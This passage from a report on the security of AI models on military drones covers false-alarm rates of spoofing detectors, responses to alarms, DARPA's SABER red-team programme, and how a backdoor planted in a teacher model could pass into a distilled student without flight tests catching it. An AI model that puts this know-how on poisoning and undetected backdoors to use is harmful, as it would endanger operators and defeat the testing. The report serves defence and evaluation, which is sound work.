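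Adding statistical features to the data raised the R² of the strength estimate from 0.685 to 0.943, and DPAD reduced prediction errors under a mixture of attacks by about 80%. DPAD took 2.7 milliseconds per sample, which would be fast enough for most flight tasks if a drone's computer could run it at that speed. DPAD is not a distillation method, and the results come from a delivery-drone dataset. An attacker who could distort the strength estimate might cause DPAD to use the wrong network.

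### Using the stage of the flight as context

A command to land is normal at the end of a mission but suspicious during take-off. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, September 2026) describes a detector that takes this context into account. It runs on the drone and reads the messages between the main computer and the flight controller, along with the drone's current and previous state, such as "takeoff", "mission" or "land". An LSTM classifies 20 messages at a time as normal or as one of four attacks: GPS spoofing, altered messages, replayed messages or a flood of messages.

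The researchers attacked a real drone by radio and recorded about 500,000 messages during 100 to 120 minutes of flight. The detector was 98.08% accurate and took about a quarter of a second to collect and classify messages. This study meets two of the three conditions, a drone and a physical attack, but the detector was not distilled.

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks. An undertrained version scored 80.77%, with an F1 of 0.7218. A detector that gave the same answer for every window of messages would get exactly these scores if one class made up 80.77% of the test data. The finished detector's precision was 0.9620 and its F1 0.9713. With the same class sizes, a detector would get these scores if its only error was to mistake every window of one rare class, 1.92% of the data, for the largest class. Other patterns of error might also fit, but if the largest class was normal flight,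 the detector may have missed one of the four attacks every time. Tufekci and Tunc don't report detection rates for each attack.

Running the detector raised the Raspberry Pi's power consumption from 2.75 to about 5.1 watts and used 3.5 of its four processor cores, leaving only half a core for other tasks. On a Jetson Nano, it added about 1 watt and used one core. A distilled student might suit the Raspberry Pi better, although Tufekci and Tunc suggest pruning instead.

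### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if attacks are rare. Let *r* be the share of windows that contain an attack, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of normal windows that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are correct = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose one window in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal windows. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal windows. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%.

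This problem doesn't show up in test results because researchers include far more attacks than a drone would normally meet. In the tests by Aboelmagd and colleagues, half of the samples were attacks. The table applies the formula to this example and to two of their detectors, using the detectors' results before evasion.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct alarms if half of windows are attacks | If 1 in 10 | If 1 in 1,000 |
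|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 99% | 1% | 99% | 92% | 9% |
| Feedforward network | 99.4% | 0.29% | 99.7% | 97% | 26% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 9.9% | 91% | 53% | 1% |

The same detector could therefore be useful near a front line, where spoofing is common, and almost useless over a farm. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the last few attacks. Even if the example detector caught every attack, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal windows instead of 1%, about half would be correct.

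A detector that runs often can raise many false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. Tufekci and Tunc's drone produced roughly 4,200 to 5,000 messages a minute, and their detector checks a new window after every five messages. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise eight to ten false alarms a minute.

Waiting for a second alarm can reduce false alarms, but the second alarm is better evidence if it comes from a different sensor. Consistency checks on tracking compare several sources for the same reason. Consecutive windows in Tufekci and Tunc's system share 15 of their 20 messages, and a gust of wind can disturb many windows, so the detector's errors are not independent. If they were, two alarms in a row would be correct 91% of the time in the example, and the detector would still catch 98% of attacks.

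### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. Tufekci and Tunc's system can discard a suspicious command, which does little harm because the operator can resend a genuine one. It can also change the route, return the drone to its launch point or land it. These actions are harder to undo, and an emergency landing in enemy territory could give the enemy the drone and its model. If every alarm forces a landing, an attacker can bring the drone down by setting off the detector.

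Ren and colleagues propose that a spoofed drone should ignore GPS and use its motion sensors to fly home. This works only for short distances because the sensors' errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. The drone also needs a correct starting position. If the student takes 27 seconds to detect the spoofing, the latest GPS positions are already false, so the software would have to start from a position recorded before the attack.

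Hickling and colleagues' procedure stops the drone when the detector raises an alarm. If about 10% of normal steps caused false alarms, a drone making 13 decisions a second would be told to stop by mistake more than once a second on average. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in midair, and a quadcopter needs a reliable position or a view of the ground to hover in place.

A drone could respond in stages. After a first alarm, it could reject the suspicious command, or rely less on the suspicious sensor and compare its readings with an independent source, such as a camera view of the ground. It would abandon the mission only if the two disagreed. An operator could help judge the alarm if the radio still worked, but a jammed drone would have to follow rules chosen before take-off. Tufekci and Tunc measured detection accuracy, delay and power consumption, but not how often their proposed responses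 would bring a drone back safely.

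## DARPA's programme to test AI-enabled drones under attack

Researchers tested most of the attacks and defences above on recordings, edited image files or laboratory benches, not on military drones during missions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, plans such tests in a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA pays companies to help build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team's targets are ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

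DARPA published the first notice, *Future Program* (2025), on 29 January 2025. In it, the agency argued that researchers had usually tested data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft with far more control than a battlefield allows. It said that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risk to deployed systems was unknown. DARPA later described the risk as "largely unknown" on its programme page, *SABER*.

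This is a fair criticism of most of the experiments above. The attacks on DroNet needed access to its Wi-Fi stream, and BarraCUDA needed days of undisturbed measurement. FlyTrap is the closest to an exception because it worked on drones in flight, but those drones were consumer models.

The full solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes laboratory results as "a large upper bound" on what attacks might achieve in practice. That is too reassuring, because a laboratory result can be an upper bound only for the attack tested, and a different attack may succeed more often. Defensive distillation kept the success rate of one attack on handwritten digit recognition below 1%, but the rate rose above that when Carlini and Wagner modified the attack.

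### What the drone exercise measures

SABER has two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make multirotor drones fail reconnaissance or strike missions. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, explains in slides titled SABER (Bastian, 2025) that these drones use AI to finish a mission after an enemy has cut off the operator. The slides include pictures credited to the manufacturer Skydio but don't name the aircraft.

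The drones will probably carry a colour camera and a thermal camera. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) to expect graphics processors and small "discriminative" models, such as detectors and trackers, which interpret data rather than generate text or images. SABER therefore excludes distilled language models such as those built on Qwen3-VL. The exercise should involve a drone and a physical attack, which are two of the three conditions, but it is not known whether the drones' models are distilled.

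DARPA plans to compare four levels of attacker knowledge: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and "hidden-box", which apparently gives the attacker the least access. The solicitation had ruled out giving the red team any weights or passwords in advance. It is unclear whether the testers will now give the red team the weights for the white-box trials or the team will have to steal them.

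The red team can combine physical objects, adversarial examples, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, which includes interference with sensors. Every attack has to work through the AI, so the team may break into a computer to steal weights but may not take over a vehicle's steering directly. This rule makes it easier to measure the risk that AI adds. However, SABER can't show whether the AI is the weakest part of the drone, because a real enemy could also attack the steering directly.

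DARPA scores the red team with a formula that combines damage, time and cost:

score = 1 / (w₁ × P + w₂ × T + w₃ × C)

*P* is the drone's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the three weights sum to 1. In each exercise, the first experiment sets a baseline with existing tools. The targets for the next three experiments are scores 10%, 20% and 40% above that baseline.

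Suppose the drones complete 80% of missions when nobody attacks them, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The table compares an invented baseline with two ways to reach the final target.

| Attack | Missions completed | P | T | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| Faster and cheaper | 40% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.56 |
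| More damaging | 14% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.56 |

Both improved attacks score 41% above the baseline, but only one makes the drone fail more often. The score helps in managing a red team, since an attack that takes a month to prepare may be useless in a war. A commander deciding whether to trust the drone would need the mission success rates.

Bastian lists the drone's failure rate under attack as the numerator of *P*. Under that definition, a more damaging attack would score worse, so the solicitation's definition is presumably the intended one.

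### Contracts, timetable and results

Three contracts are public. In awards dated 1 February 2026, BAE Systems received $3,888,370 (DARPA award notice, 2026) and Lockheed Martin received $4,699,075 (second DARPA award notice, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The contracts total about $12.6 million, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) notes that more may follow.

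No results from SABER were public by early December 2026. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in November 2025, but the first known awards came three months later. If February 2026 was the first month of the 24-month plan, the schedule is:

| Stage | Months of the programme | Estimated dates |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | February–May 2026 |
| Ground vehicle exercise | 5–13 | June 2026–February 2027 |
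| Drone exercise | 14–22 | March–November 2027 |
| Final reports | 23–24 | December 2027–January 2028 |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting at least seven days. By this estimate, the red team may already have attacked the ground vehicle three times, but the drone tests have not begun. The public may learn little from the tests even after they end, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance of Secret or above and DARPA has to approve any publication.

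### What field tests could settle

Benchmarks are good for comparing many models under the same attack. *RedPhys* (2026), for example, is a test platform that measures failures in models that act in the physical world, such as wrong action predictions and planning errors. A field test can show whether such an error matters to the mission. A tracker might lose its target for half a second and recover, or a planner might keep the drone away from a wall despite a wrong output. In *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) call the link between perception errors and flight behaviour "critically underexplored".

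Comparing access levels could be even more useful, because it would show how much stolen weights help an attacker. If white-box attacks made many missions fail and black-box attacks made few fail, builders would have a strong reason to encrypt the model on every drone. If both worked about equally well, encryption would still protect the builder's investment but would do little to protect the other drones from attack. No experiment described so far has made this comparison on a drone in flight.

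Such comparisons take many flights. If an attack lowers mission success from 80% to 60%, testers need about 80 flights with the attack and 80 without it for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, according to a standard statistical calculation. If the attack lowers success to 40%, they need only about 23 of each. A week could be long enough to test one or two attacks this thoroughly, but not every combination of method, access level and weather. SABER is therefore more likely to reveal large weaknesses than to measure small ones.

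### What the tests would miss about teachers

Bastian identifies eight points where an attacker could interfere with a drone's AI, from the scenery in front of the camera to the database of training images. The attacks include tampering with the model itself and planting a backdoor trigger. Most laboratory studies cover a much narrower range. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

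The diagram includes model training but no teacher. If the developers distil their model, somebody could have planted a backdoor in the teacher before the exercise started. The red team would notice nothing unless it happened to show the drone the right trigger, however many flights it watched. A high mission success rate is therefore weak evidence that a distilled model has no backdoor.

SABER covers part of this problem. A bidder asked whether the drone's developers would definitely train on images the red team had poisoned. DARPA gave no guarantee but answered that "we will test poisoned data pipelines". If those developers use distillation when they retrain the model, the exercise could show whether an intruder can corrupt the student through its data, but not whether the original teacher was safe.

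Testers could close some of the gap by asking for the teacher, the distillation data and a full-precision copy of the student. They could then check where each came from and run backdoor detectors before the first flight. They could also plant a harmless backdoor in a teacher, let the developers distil it as usual, and see whether they notice. That would test the developers' checks as well as the model, and most of this work would need no aircraft.

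The problem is harder when the teacher is a large public model. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes government red-team exercises at leading AI companies. Its precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. But the proposal acknowledges that it is unclear how to test for poisoning of pre-training data, the huge collection of material a model first learns from. A military that used such a model as a teacher would have the same difficulty.

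### Defences that small drones can't afford

SABER looks for weaknesses and does not develop remedies. DARPA told bidders that it was "not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the drone's developers. In its announcement, Kitware also promises techniques to protect against attacks, which seems to go beyond SABER's remit.

In their survey, published in January 2026, Sharifi and colleagues consider which defences suit drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). They come from several American universities and Collins Aerospace, and one of them, Alfred Chen, also co-led the work on FlyTrap.

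| Defence | Assessment for small drones |
|---|---|
| Switching radio frequencies to avoid jamming | Suitable and widely used |
| Antenna arrays that cancel a jammer's signal | Too large and heavy, and use too much power |
| Blurring or compressing camera images | Low cost |
| Comparing the camera with a laser scanner or depth sensor | Medium cost, but many cheap drones have only a camera |
| Adversarial training | High cost |
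| Running several different models on each image | Too much computation for onboard processors |
| Secure boot | Often missing from cheap drones |

A developer does nearly all the computing for adversarial training on the ground, before the drone flies, so Sharifi and colleagues' claim that the method requires too much computing for small drones is questionable. Stronger objections are that adversarial training helps small networks less than large ones and reduces accuracy on normal images.

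Running several models is different because the drone has to do the extra computation on every frame. The survey is less consistent about combining sensors, which it rates as moderately demanding but later describes as more than small drones can compute. The amount of processing probably depends on the sensor, since a simple distance reading takes far less than a laser scan of the whole scene.

The cheapest hardware lacks secure boot, but Jetson boards support it. Sharifi and colleagues note that few camera defences have run on actual drone hardware, where vibration blurs the image and the flight controller needs results without delay.

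### Rules that cover onboard models

The civil aviation rules in these surveys cover the aircraft's movements, not its neural networks. The US Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule requires drones to broadcast their identity, position, speed and altitude. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes restrictions on flying near airports and critical infrastructure, which manufacturers usually load onto the drone in advance. Such rules can limit the harm a fooled model does, but they set no standard for how a developer trains the model or how well it resists an adversarial patch. It is less clear whether more general airworthiness rules in America or Europe apply to the onboard model.

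The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including American military drones with onboard models. It doesn't supply the tools or trained attackers needed for a realistic test. Seven weeks after the manual took effect, DARPA announced SABER because it thought both were lacking.

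The US defence law for 2026, which Congress enacted in December 2025, goes further on paper. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems and required a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. ARI, a campaign group that lobbied for this section, says the framework will cover supply chains, tampering and theft. All three matter to a builder who distils a model from a downloaded teacher and deploys it on a drone in enemy territory.

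Section 1513 doesn't yet give drone builders a standard to meet. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must first develop the framework and then write it into its procurement rules. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* warns that writing the new regulations some of the law's provisions require can take two to four years or longer. The drone exercise could therefore finish before the rules take effect, giving the Pentagon time to use the results in writing them.
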